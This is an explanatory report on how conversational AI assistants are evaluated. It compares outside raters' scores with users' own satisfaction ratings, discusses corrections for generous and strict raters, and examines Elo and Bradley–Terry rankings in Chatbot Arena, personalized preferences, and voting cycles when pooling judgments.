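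Three outside raters then read 100 of the conversations, 20 from each rating level, and scored them from the user's point of view. For two of the measures below, the researchers counted scores of 3 to 5 as positive and 1 or 2 as negative.

| | Correlation | Same verdict (positive or negative) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with one another | 0.70 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Raters with users | 0.24 | 61% | 0.22 |

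The 61% is only one percentage point higher than someone would have scored by calling every conversation positive without reading it, because users had rated 60 of the 100 conversations 3 or higher.

The raters must have disagreed with users about which conversations were better, because uniform strictness would not lower the correlation. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to the raters' stricter standards, since the raters' average was 2.7 and the users' was 3.4. But 3.4 is the average of all 5,000 ratings. The sample had equal numbers of conversations at each user rating, so the users' average in it was 3.0, only 0.3 above the raters'.

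### Why agreement among raters is not enough

Outside raters can agree with one another because they all see the same transcript and lack the same information. Suppose Ben is following a pancake recipe and asks how hot the pan should be. The answer is correct but comes after the first pancake has burnt. Three people who read the transcript see a polite user and a finished recipe, and each gives the conversation a 5. Ben gives it a 2. The raters' agreement shows that they can judge the transcript consistently, but only a comparison with Ben's rating can show whether they are measuring his experience.

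Random error is unlikely to explain the gap in the TWIZ study. If raters and users were measuring the same thing, and each made random errors, the correlation between them would be

r = √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the raters' and users' scores. Reliability is the correlation we would expect between two independent scores of the same kind for the same conversation. For the raters it was about 0.70. A correlation of 0.24 with users would therefore require the users' reliability to be 0.24² / 0.70 = 0.08, which would make their ratings almost entirely random. A sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty, but even if the true correlation were 0.42, near the top of the plausible range, the users' reliability would have to be only 0.25.

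Chu and colleagues' study shows that raters can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with the user. Over 45 days, 51 people at a university looked for information they actually wanted, with another person playing the assistant, and scored their conversations from 0 to 4. Outside raters in groups of three then scored conversations from the user's point of view and revised their scores in stages.

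| Stage | Agreement among raters (kappa) | Exact match with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Scored independently | −0.13 | 33% |
| Reconsidered alone | 0.18 | 31% |
| Saw one another's scores | 0.40 | 36% |
| Discussed the conversation | 0.96 | 35% |

The first kappa understates how well the raters agreed, because it counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. In more than 85% of cases, all three raters had given the same score or one had differed by a single point. Still, discussion brought the raters into almost perfect agreement with each other but hardly improved how well they matched the user.

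Agreement was more informative when the raters reached it independently. When all three gave the same score at the start, that score matched the user's 62% of the time. When only two agreed, their score matched the user's 48% of the time, and the third rater's score matched it 37% of the time. Keeping only the majority score therefore discards useful information.

In 33 conversations, the user's score and the raters' score differed by at least two points, and in 29 of these the user's was lower. Eight of those users complained that the answers were too short, three that they were too long, and two that they came too slowly. The outside raters were too generous in these cases, whereas those in the TWIZ study were slightly too strict. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), an expert was also stricter than users, giving a low score to 56% of 100 chatbot conversations, compared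 with 40% for the users. An evaluator therefore can't correct outside ratings by adding a fixed amount.

Instructions can widen the gap between workers' ratings and the user's own satisfaction. Siro and colleagues told their workers to rely on evidence in the conversation, such as a user saying they liked a suggestion, and not on personal taste. This is sensible, but a disappointed user who says nothing will look content. In some conversations, all the workers thought the suggestions were good and that the user had not reacted rationally. If the aim is to measure that user's satisfaction, the user's reaction is the evidence, and the workers' opinion of the suggestions is irrelevant.

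LLM judges, which now do much of this rating, have the same limitation. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and two language models judged which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. The models agreed with people more (an average kappa of 0.34) than people agreed with one another (0.19). This suggests that a language model can stand in for an outside rater, but it doesn't show that either one's ratings match what the user felt.

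Outside ratings can be more useful for comparing whole assistants. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) describes a 2018 comparison of 15 chatbots in which users' average ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of Amazon employees. Averaging largely cancels out errors about individual conversations, but not a preference that the outside raters share and users don't, such as one for longer replies.

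### Personality and ratings

*Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) tested whether users' personalities could predict their ratings. An experimental chatbot offered to tell users a story about a party. During the story, it asked questions whose answers indicated how agreeable or extraverted they were, such as whether they would have checked on a guest who looked sad. Of the 760 people who received the offer, 532 accepted. The researchers could analyze the 195 who answered the questions clearly and rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

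More agreeable users gave higher ratings. On a scale from 0 to 2, each extra point of agreeableness was associated with a rating about 0.3 higher. Extraverted users also tended to give higher ratings, but that result was not statistically significant. Together the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variance in ratings.

The two traits are therefore nearly useless for predicting one person's rating. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator who predicts the average for everyone will typically be wrong by about 1.5 points. Taking both traits into account would reduce the error to about 1.47 points.

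But more than 4.5% of the variation may depend on the user, because the study measured only two traits. A person might be a strict rater, or strongly prefer short answers, without being unusual in either trait. The study also measured agreeableness roughly, using two questions with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.42 in a pilot study. If the whole 4.5% came from agreeableness, correcting for this would raise it to about 4.5 / 0.42 = 11%. The true figure could be higher still, because agreeable people were overrepresented, which makes the effect of agreeableness harder to detect. Part of the remaining variation comes from differences in how well each conversation went.

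Papangelis and colleagues think agreeable people rate more generously, but acknowledge these users may have had better conversations. A cooperative person may put up with a chatbot's limitations and get more out of it.

Users who chose to hear the story gave an average rating of 3.63, and those who declined gave 3.00. The story may have caused some of this difference, but people who accept such an offer may also tend to give higher ratings. If an evaluator tests one assistant on enthusiastic volunteers and another on ordinary customers, two equally good assistants could easily get average ratings this far apart.

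### How a reference answer changes scores

People's scores are also pulled towards a number or example they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested this on 77 crowd workers who rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence. The workers could use any numbers they liked, and about half also saw a reference reply with a score of 100 for each quality.

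The reference raised workers' average score from 58.9 to 72.9 when they rated both qualities on one screen, and from 61.3 to 69.0 when they rated each quality on a separate screen. It also changed their agreement. The intraclass correlations below measure how consistent the raters were, with 1 as perfect consistency.

| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
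| Coherence, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons. The reference may have led workers to use the numbers in the same way, which is what an evaluator wants, or it may have pulled their ratings towards 100 whatever they thought of the reply. Workers saw the reference text and its score together, so the experiment cannot show whether the text or the score had the effect.

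An evaluator who includes a sample answer in the instructions should therefore show every rater the same one and keep it when testing the next version of the assistant. Otherwise, higher ratings caused by a new sample answer could look like an improvement in the assistant.

### Comparing generous and strict users

Suppose Ana is a generous rater and Ben a strict one. If each tried two assistants, A and B, they would give these scores:

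| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 |

Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer assistant A to assistant B. If Ana rates only B and gives it a 4, and Ben rates only A and gives it a 3, the evaluator will conclude the opposite, that B is better.

The simplest remedy is to have each user rate both assistants. Ana rates A 1 point higher than B, and Ben rates it 2 points higher, so A's average lead is 1.5 points, and their different standards don't affect it. Half the users should start with A and half with B, because users may judge the second assistant by comparison with the first.

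Chu and colleagues made a similar comparison using only pairs of conversations that the same user had scored differently. Outside raters put these in the same order as the user about 71% of the time, both before and after discussion. Because each pair was scored by one user, differences in how users apply the scale cannot explain the other 29%.

When users can't all rate both assistants equally often, the evaluator can center the scores by subtracting each user's own average. Suppose Ana has nine conversations with B and one with A, while Ben has nine with A and one with B, and each always gives an assistant the same score. The raw averages are 3.2 for A and 3.7 for B, which is the wrong order. Ana's average is 4.1 and Ben's is 2.8. After centering, A averages +0.27 and B averages −0.27. This corrects the order, but A's lead is only 0.54, instead of the 1.5 that equal numbers of conversations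 would give, because each user's average depends on which assistant they used more.

A statistical model avoids this by estimating the users' generosity and the assistants' quality together. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, used a model of this kind when people scored live conversations with several versions of a chatbot:

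Sᵢⱼ = Mᵢ + Bⱼ + error

Here Sᵢⱼ is the score that person j gives to version i, Mᵢ is the version's quality, and Bⱼ is the person's generosity. In the example with ten conversations each, an ordinary least-squares fit of this equation recovers A's full lead of 1.5. Kulikov and colleagues used a Bayesian version, in which they assumed that extreme generosity or strictness is rare. It also produces a measure of uncertainty for each estimate.

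At least some users have to rate more than one assistant. Otherwise, neither centering nor a model can separate differences between assistants from differences between users. If Ana rates only B, and Ben only A, each user's average is their single score, so both centered scores are 0. With a model, a higher score from Ana could still mean either that B is better or that Ana is generous.

Some researchers also adjust for how much of the scale each person uses. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) collected scores from 0 to 100, then subtracted each worker's mean and divided by that worker's standard deviation. If Ana and Ben each rate both assistants once, this makes their preferences for A look equally strong. The adjustment is appropriate if Ben only spreads his scores more widely than Ana does, but it hides a real difference if he minds the gap between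 the assistants more.

All these corrections treat a user's low average as a habit of rating harshly. But if both assistants keep mishearing Ben's accent, his low scores are accurate, and centering hides the problem by giving him the same average as everyone else. An evaluator should therefore also report uncorrected averages for different groups of users. The models also can't represent differences in taste with a single generosity term for each person. If Ana prefers assistant A and Ben prefers B, the model treats that difference as error.

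### More raters, and trained ones

Averaging several outside raters makes their scores steadier. Müller and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.30 for one worker's satisfaction score and 0.12 for humanness. With about five raters per conversation, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness, which match their results. They also report a reliability of zero on most scales when their model has no term for each rater, and they attribute this to differences in how strict the raters are. This explanation is hard to accept, because the calculations with and without the term compare the same differences between conversations with the same total variation, and should give similar answers. The zeros may come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

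Training is another way to make raters more consistent. For Schmitt and Ultes's Interaction Quality measure, several trained raters listen to a recording and, after every exchange, score the conversation so far. Deriu and colleagues explain that the median of these scores is the Interaction Quality at that point. The raters were advanced students of computer science and engineering who followed strict guidelines, though Ultes and colleagues call them experts.

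Ultes and colleagues compared these scores with users' own scores for each exchange in 128 calls, which 38 people had made to a bus information system in a laboratory. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.66, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.5. Ultes and colleagues concluded that expert ratings are similar enough to replace user ratings for most purposes, such as detecting that a call is going badly, and are much easier to collect.

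The correlation may be somewhat too high, because by convention both sets of scores started every call at 5. They also trained programs to predict users' scores. The best one identified the right score 50% of the time, averaged over the five levels, compared with 20% for guessing. The same kind of program was right only 34% of the time when they trained it on the experts' scores instead.

The method also worked much less well for an assistant with many functions. When Bodigutla and colleagues tried it on Alexa, Interaction Quality correlated with users' ratings at only 0.32. Someone who calls a bus line has one obvious goal, but Alexa users move from one request to another. The raters could hardly agree on where a new goal began (a kappa of 0.16), so they could hardly judge progress towards it.

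Raters agreed more closely with users when they judged each Alexa response separately, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with users' ratings of the response. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), which describes the same study, reports a correlation of 0.94 between raters, so they still agreed with each other more than with the users.

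Companies also use trained raters for whole conversations. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) reports that pairs of these raters agreed 79% to 86% of the time on a five-point scale, counting scores one point apart as agreement. Two people picking scores at random would agree 52% of the time by that standard, and more often if they both favoured the same part of the scale. Since the Alexa raters did so much better on single responses, a company could ask trained raters to score those and ask users about the whole conversation.

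## Comparing assistants in pairs, and telling taste from chance

With pairwise comparisons, an evaluator no longer has to correct for generous and strict raters. Chatbot Arena, a free public website now called Arena, collects choices rather than scores because it would be hard to get so many visitors to apply the same grading standard (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A visitor types any request, gets replies from two language models, and picks the better reply, declares a tie or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

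People use rating scales very differently. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%. Annotators agreed somewhat more when they compared items in pairs. Each person's ranking then correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores.

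*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* compared users' ratings of conversations with experts' choices between them. Two experts read about 400 pairs of conversations with the same chatbot and chose the one in each pair that they thought would make a user more likely to come back. When the users' ratings differed by one point, the experts' choice contradicted the ratings 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the ratings differed by four points, the experts still contradicted them 16% of the time. The experts had not taken part in the conversations, so some of these disagreements may be due to their own errors.

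Choosing between assistants is not always better than rating them. Smith, Hsu and colleagues compared five methods in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) and found that none was best overall. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when the chatbots clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the conversation. Comparing whole conversations worked better for differences that emerge over several turns, such as the average length of replies. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well when two chatbots were alike except for a slight difference in quality. Comparing every pair also takes much more work as the number of assistants grows, because 20 assistants form 190 pairs.

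### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Evaluators can rank assistants without comparing every pair if they use a model that estimates each assistant's strength. Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each assistant has a rating, R, and the ratings give A's expected score against B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 120 points gives about 0.67. After the vote, A's rating changes:

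new R_A = R_A + K (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A lost. K determines how far one result can move the rating. If K is 32 and both assistants start at 1,000, the winner of the first comparison goes up to 1,016 and the loser drops to 984. An unexpected win moves the ratings further than an expected one.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose A wins the first five comparisons and B wins the next five. B finishes 50 points ahead because later results count for more. Giving later results more weight makes sense for a chess player who improves with practice, but most language models do not change between votes. In one test with three models, *Elo Uncovered* (2023) reports a gap between the best and worst of 483 points with a single ordering of the results, and 376 points when averaged over 100 orderings.

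The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each assistant has a fixed strength, s, so the order of the votes makes no difference:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and B beats C in 20 of 30. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4 / (4 + 2) and 2 / (2 + 1) are both 67%. The model predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time (4 / (4 + 1)), even though nobody has compared them. Suppose a fourth assistant, D, beats C in 30 of 40 comparisons, which gives it a strength of 3. D has won 75% of its comparisons and A only 67%, but the model ranks A higher because A faced a stronger opponent.

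Real votes rarely fit so neatly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. It usually works with their logarithms, ξ = ln s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

The unit of ξ is the logit. A lead of 0.69 logits means twice the strength, or 120 points on the Elo scale.

In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the new method gave more stable ratings and better estimates of uncertainty. The two methods ranked the models in almost the same order. Arena's *FAQ* still names Bradley–Terry as the method. Arena now also reports a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

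A small set of votes may not meet the Bradley-Terry model's requirements. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two, that the comparisons be an unbiased sample and that a chain of comparisons connect every pair of assistants. The votes must also include wins in both directions. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957: however the assistants are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. If an assistant has won every comparison, a higher strength always fits the votes better, so the best estimate of its strength is infinite. This seldom happens with thousands of votes, but it can easily happen with one user's votes.

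### Personal rankings for 115 users

Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that a single Bradley–Terry ranking of everyone's votes treats differences between users as random variation around one shared order. They calculate that Chatbot Arena's early users gave fewer than three votes each on average, far too few to show most users' individual preferences.

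A few users voted much more often. In an early set of votes on 20 models, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, found 115 people, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. These people had made 59 different queries on average. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models for each person using only that person's votes, then compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models.

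| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Range across users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 43% | 10% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users. They suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences than Elo, which averages them out.

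### What 59 votes can show

A personal ranking can differ from the overall one because the person has different tastes or because they have cast few votes. Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes give each of 20 models about 59 × 2 / 20 = 5.9 appearances. The standard error of a win rate near 50%, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the true value, is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5.9) = 0.21

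Suppose that in the long run Ana would choose one model 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. After six appearances each, the model she likes less will have more wins 16% of the time and the same number 18% of the time. A ranking of 20 models involves 190 pairs, so Ana's will contain many mistakes even if her taste is average. Someone with 25 votes sees each model only two or three times, and the standard error of each model's win rate rises to 0.32.

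To estimate how much this lowers the correlation, suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 and all users have identical tastes. With 59 votes, the true differences make up 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.21²), or about 35%, of the variance in a user's measured win rates. The expected correlation with the true ranking is roughly the square root of this, 0.59. With 25 votes it is 0.43, the same as the average for Elo. The 0.15 is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a correlation of 0.43 could arise with little or no difference in taste.

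The significance tests have the same problem. With 20 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant. A user whose correlation is lower may not have voted enough.

The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is another reason to doubt the conclusion, because both figures come from the same votes. If people's choices had nothing to do with the overall ranking, Elo's clear positive correlation would be hard to explain. We would also not expect the two methods to agree so closely on 130,000 votes if Bradley–Terry really measured something that Elo missed.

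Small samples probably account for some of the gap. If Ana has seen a model once and it won, Elo raises its rating by about 16 points and leaves it near the middle. Bradley–Terry can give it an infinite strength and rank it above a model that won nine times out of ten. Even with six appearances, an average model will win them all or lose them all about 3% of the time, so with 20 such models, nearly half of users would have at least one that did. But a model that wins every comparison is usually a good one, so these extreme estimates should not remove almost all of the correlation. The calculation may also contain an error.

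Gârbacea and colleagues report one result that noise alone could not produce. They trained a program to predict a person's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of that person's requests. Its errors were 35% smaller for Elo ratings, and 12% smaller for Bradley–Terry ratings, than if it had predicted the average ratings for everyone. However, they tested it on only 18 users and chose its design by how well it did on those same 18, so it would probably do worse on new people.

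### Splitting each user's votes in half

An evaluator can measure the noise directly by checking whether a person's votes agree with one another:

1. Divide each user's votes at random into two halves, keeping votes from the same conversation together.
2. Rank the models from each half, and calculate the correlation, r, between the two rankings.
3. Repeat this with many random splits and average the results. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of people's choices between responses that contain advertising, used 100 splits.
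4. Correct for the fact that each half has only half the votes. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full ranking as R = 2r / (1 + r).

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) explains that the square root of R estimates the correlation a noise-free prediction would reach. The overall ranking comes from so many votes that we can treat it as nearly noise-free, so a user with exactly average taste should have a correlation of about √R with it.

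If the halves have a correlation of only 0.1, R is 0.18 and its square root is 0.43, so noise alone would explain the average of 0.43 that Gârbacea and colleagues found with Elo. If the halves have a correlation of 0.6, R is 0.75 and its square root is 0.87. Dividing the observed average by 0.87 then gives a true correlation of about 0.5, which would mean that people's tastes really differ from the overall ranking.

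Gârbacea and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty in the average correlation, giving a range of 0.39 to 0.48 for Elo. That range shows that the 0.43 was not due to chance in which 115 people they studied, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.43 and 1 exists because each person voted so few times.

The evaluator should also compare half of Ana's votes with half of Ben's, since the two halves of Ana's votes might agree only because she likes the same strong models as everyone else. If her halves agree with each other no better than they agree with Ben's, her votes show no sign of a personal taste.

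*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used a check of this kind to rule out noise. It measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed language models' accuracy on each question. For each model, the pattern of changes across questions was similar in two random halves of the runs, with an average correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark. Different models' patterns were almost unrelated, so the differences between models were real.

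Splitting the votes doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice, which an evaluator would need for measuring test–retest agreement.

### Predicting a user's other choices

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) asked whether some of a person's choices help predict that person's other choices. They used two datasets that link each choice to the person who made it. They analyzed 1,029 people from PRISM and 200 people, with a median of 225 choices each, from Community Alignment.

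A language model first turns each response into a long list of numbers, e. The program then gives the response a score for user u:

score = e · (p + dᵤ)

Here p is a list of weights that everyone shares, and dᵤ is user u's departure from it. The program scores a response by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The difference between two responses' scores gives the probability that the user prefers one to the other. If people have lasting tastes that the program can detect, dᵤ should improve its predictions of choices it has not seen.

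On Community Alignment, the program predicted about 67% of the unseen choices, three percentage points more than a general-purpose scoring model. When Eldagla and colleagues removed dᵤ, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Including dᵤ did not improve predictions even for the 37 people with at least 250 choices. For people new to the program, estimating dᵤ from five choices reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, because the estimate was fitting noise.

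They also checked whether the program could find tastes that existed, by altering the PRISM data to give two groups of users opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the program would have found strong tastes of that kind. It might have missed weaker ones, or tastes for something that the list of numbers represents poorly. In another test with artificial users, it matched only about half of them to the taste they had been given. The third of choices it got wrong on Community Alignment could therefore reflect chance, or tastes it could not detect.

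### How much tastes for particular features vary

After 59 votes, Ana has seen each of the 20 models about six times, but nearly every vote was a choice between a longer and a shorter response. Her votes therefore make it easier to estimate how much she cares about length than how she ranks the models. Votes from many people can also show how widely these tastes vary, even if each person voted only once or twice.

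Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, took this approach. They used 115,396 English-language votes from Arena, collected in the summers of 2024 and 2025, to fit a choice model, and kept another 12,921 for testing. They recorded 13 features of each response, including its length and whether it contained a table, an emoji or a link. A language model also scored its factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The value of a response to user i is

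Vᵢ = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + … + δ − aᵢL(s)

Each x is a feature of the response, and each βᵢ is the weight that user i gives it. δ covers anything else that makes a particular language model's responses more or less popular. L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of s instead of 10, and aᵢ is how much user i cares about accuracy. The weights also depend on the request, so the same user can want a longer answer to one question than to another. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in value between two responses, in logits, gives the probability that the user picks one over the other. A user can also reject both.

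Fradkin and colleagues assumed that the weight on each feature follows a normal distribution across people, and they estimated its mean and standard deviation rather than each person's weights.

| Feature | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Users with the opposite taste to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% prefer shorter responses |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% prefer no table |
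| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% prefer no emoji |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | about 48% prefer a link |

A user prefers no table if their weight on tables is below zero. Zero is 0.16 / 0.78 = 0.21 standard deviations below the mean, and 42% of a normal distribution lies below that point. For length, zero is 0.39 / 0.30 = 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, and about 10% of the distribution lies below it (9% using unrounded figures). About 90% of users therefore prefer a longer response if all else is equal, but users are almost evenly divided over tables.

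The average user would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. This rises to 72% for a user whose preference for tables is one standard deviation above average, and falls to 35% for a user one standard deviation below. A developer who looked only at the average would add tables, even though many users prefer responses without them.

The estimate that 42% of users dislike tables is uncertain. The standard deviation of 0.78 has a standard error of 0.19, so the plausible range is roughly 35% to 44%, even if the weights really are normally distributed. The estimate also depends heavily on that assumption. If 96% of users didn't care about tables (a weight of 0) and the other 4% had a weight of 4, the mean would still be 0.16 and the standard deviation still 0.78, but nobody would dislike tables.

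Accuracy had the largest effect on people's choices, mostly because they avoided responses with bad mistakes. The average user would choose a response with an accuracy score of 7 over one with a score of 3 in 73% of comparisons, but would choose a 10 over a 7 in only 57%. By comparison, a response one standard deviation longer would win 60% of the time. The weight given to accuracy also varied between users. An estimated 16% gave it none, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight.

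Fradkin and colleagues had assumed that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. When they dropped this assumption, their model fitted equally well with 10% of users mildly preferring inaccuracy, so the votes cannot show whether such users exist. Some apparent indifference to accuracy may also come from mistakes in the accuracy scores. A second language model rated 81% of responses the same as the first did (low, middling or high), but the two sets of ratings often differed for middling responses.

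### How pooled votes reveal differences in taste

Votes from mostly unidentified people can show how much people differ, because differences in taste change how often the weaker response wins. Suppose response A is 2 logits better than response B, leaving aside a table in A. If nobody cares about tables, A wins 88% of the time. If half of users add 2 logits for a table and the other half subtract 2, A wins 98% of the time with the first group and 50% with the second, or 74% overall. The average weight on tables is zero in both cases, so B's extra wins come from the difference in taste.

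Fradkin and colleagues checked this method on simulated votes with known tastes, and it recovered the larger standard deviations to within about 5% on average. On real votes, letting tastes and the effect of the request vary improved the predictions only slightly, raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 39% to 40%. We would not expect a large improvement, because the model has no information about who is voting, and the fact that 42% of people dislike tables doesn't show whether a particular voter does.

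### The predicted benefit of knowing the user

Fradkin and colleagues then used their model to predict what would happen if a service chose responses to suit each user. They collected answers to 4,916 requests from ten language models and created 1,000 simulated users by drawing weights from the estimated distributions. They compared each way of choosing a response with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average value of the ten. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so which one ranked highest matters less than how much the choice depended on the user.

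| How the service chooses | Predicted win rate over Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Best of ten models' responses for the average user | 54% |
| Best of ten models' responses for this user | 65% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Best of ten Gemini 2.5 Pro responses for this user | 61% |

Choosing by the request alone gained little, partly because the service still chose Gemini's answer for 61% of requests, and each of those counted as half a win. Also knowing the user accounted for 69% of the total gain in value. If each simulated user had to choose one model for everything, 53% of them would be best served by a model other than Gemini. The service also served users better with models that did worse on benchmarks. The models it picked for individual users averaged 63 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, compared with 70 for Gemini.

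Some of the gain comes from having ten answers to choose from, because a language model's answers vary between attempts. When all ten answers came from Gemini, the one picked as best for the user won 61% of the time.

Generating ten answers and using only one is expensive, so Fradkin and colleagues also tested services that pick a model before generating any answers. A service with perfect information about each user's tastes that always gave that user the same model won 55% of the time. One that chose a model based only on the request won 50%, no better than always using Gemini.

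A real service would have to learn a user's tastes. In each round of the simulation, the service showed the user one answer from the model it rated best and another from a model picked at random, then used the user's choice to update its estimate of the user's weights. After 10 choices, it had gained 29% of the extra value that perfect knowledge of the user would bring. After 40, it had gained 58% and won 60% of the time. As before, these results are for choosing from ten finished answers. When the service had to pick one model in advance, its win rate after 40 choices was only 53%.

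The service could instead give Gemini up to four instructions based on what the user likes, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out links. Fradkin and colleagues generated new answers this way for 100 simulated users and 100 requests. The model predicted that the intended user would prefer the tailored answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, but that the average user would prefer it only 49% of the time. An evaluator who asked a random sample of people to judge these answers would therefore conclude that the instructions had not improved them.

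Links contributed 42% of the gain from these instructions, and the model gives credit even for broken links. Without that credit, tailored answers would beat the same baseline 61% of the time, slightly less than the 64% for choosing among ten models' ordinary answers.

### Lasting tastes and passing ones

No real person judged the personalized answers in any of these tests. The simulated users had tastes drawn from the estimated distributions, and the model that produced those estimates also determined which answers they preferred. The learning test was especially favourable because the service started with the distribution of tastes and no user's tastes changed. Learning from 40 choices would probably work less well with real people.

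The estimated spread may also partly reflect one person wanting different things on different occasions. The model treats every vote as if it came from a new person. If Ana wants a table when she is comparing phones but not when she asks how to comfort a friend, her votes will produce the same kind of upsets as two people with opposite tastes. The model accounts for the request only through three summary scores. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate lasting differences between users from changes within one user. If much of the spread comes from such changes, a service will gain much less from learning a user's past choices.

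Eldagla and colleagues did link votes to users, and they found no benefit from personal weights. This does not rule out the tastes in the Arena study, because they used other collections of choices and their program had to learn tastes from a long list of numbers instead of a few named features. Some of the tastes that vary most would also seldom affect a vote. Only 6% of the Arena responses contained a table, so at most about seven of Ana's 59 votes would compare a response with a table to one without.

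An evaluator could find out which tastes last by collecting votes from the same people over several weeks, estimating each person's weights from the early votes, and using those weights to predict the later votes. If Ana's weights predict her later votes better than Ben's weights do, her taste has lasted at least that long.

Ranking many assistants for one person takes far more votes than comparing two. To reduce the standard error of each win rate to 0.05, Ana would have to see each assistant 100 times. That takes 1,000 votes for 20 assistants, but only 100 for two.

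## Combining different users' judgments into one score

Few people will cast the hundreds of votes that a personal ranking needs, so evaluators usually pool everyone's judgments into one score. The pooling method matters mainly when users disagree, because "the best assistant" could then mean either the one that most users prefer to its rivals or the one that benefits users most on average, and these may be different assistants.

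### Majorities that form a cycle

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give these results for three older language models on a test of formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Suppose Ana cares only about accuracy, Ben only about speed, and a third user, Cara, only about short answers. They would rank the models like this:

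- Ana: GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5
- Ben: Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4
- Cara: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5

Of three users, Ana and Cara prefer GPT-4 to Qwen1.5, Ana and Ben prefer Qwen1.5 to GPT-3.5, and Ben and Cara prefer GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever model the evaluator ranks first, two of the three users prefer the same other model. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

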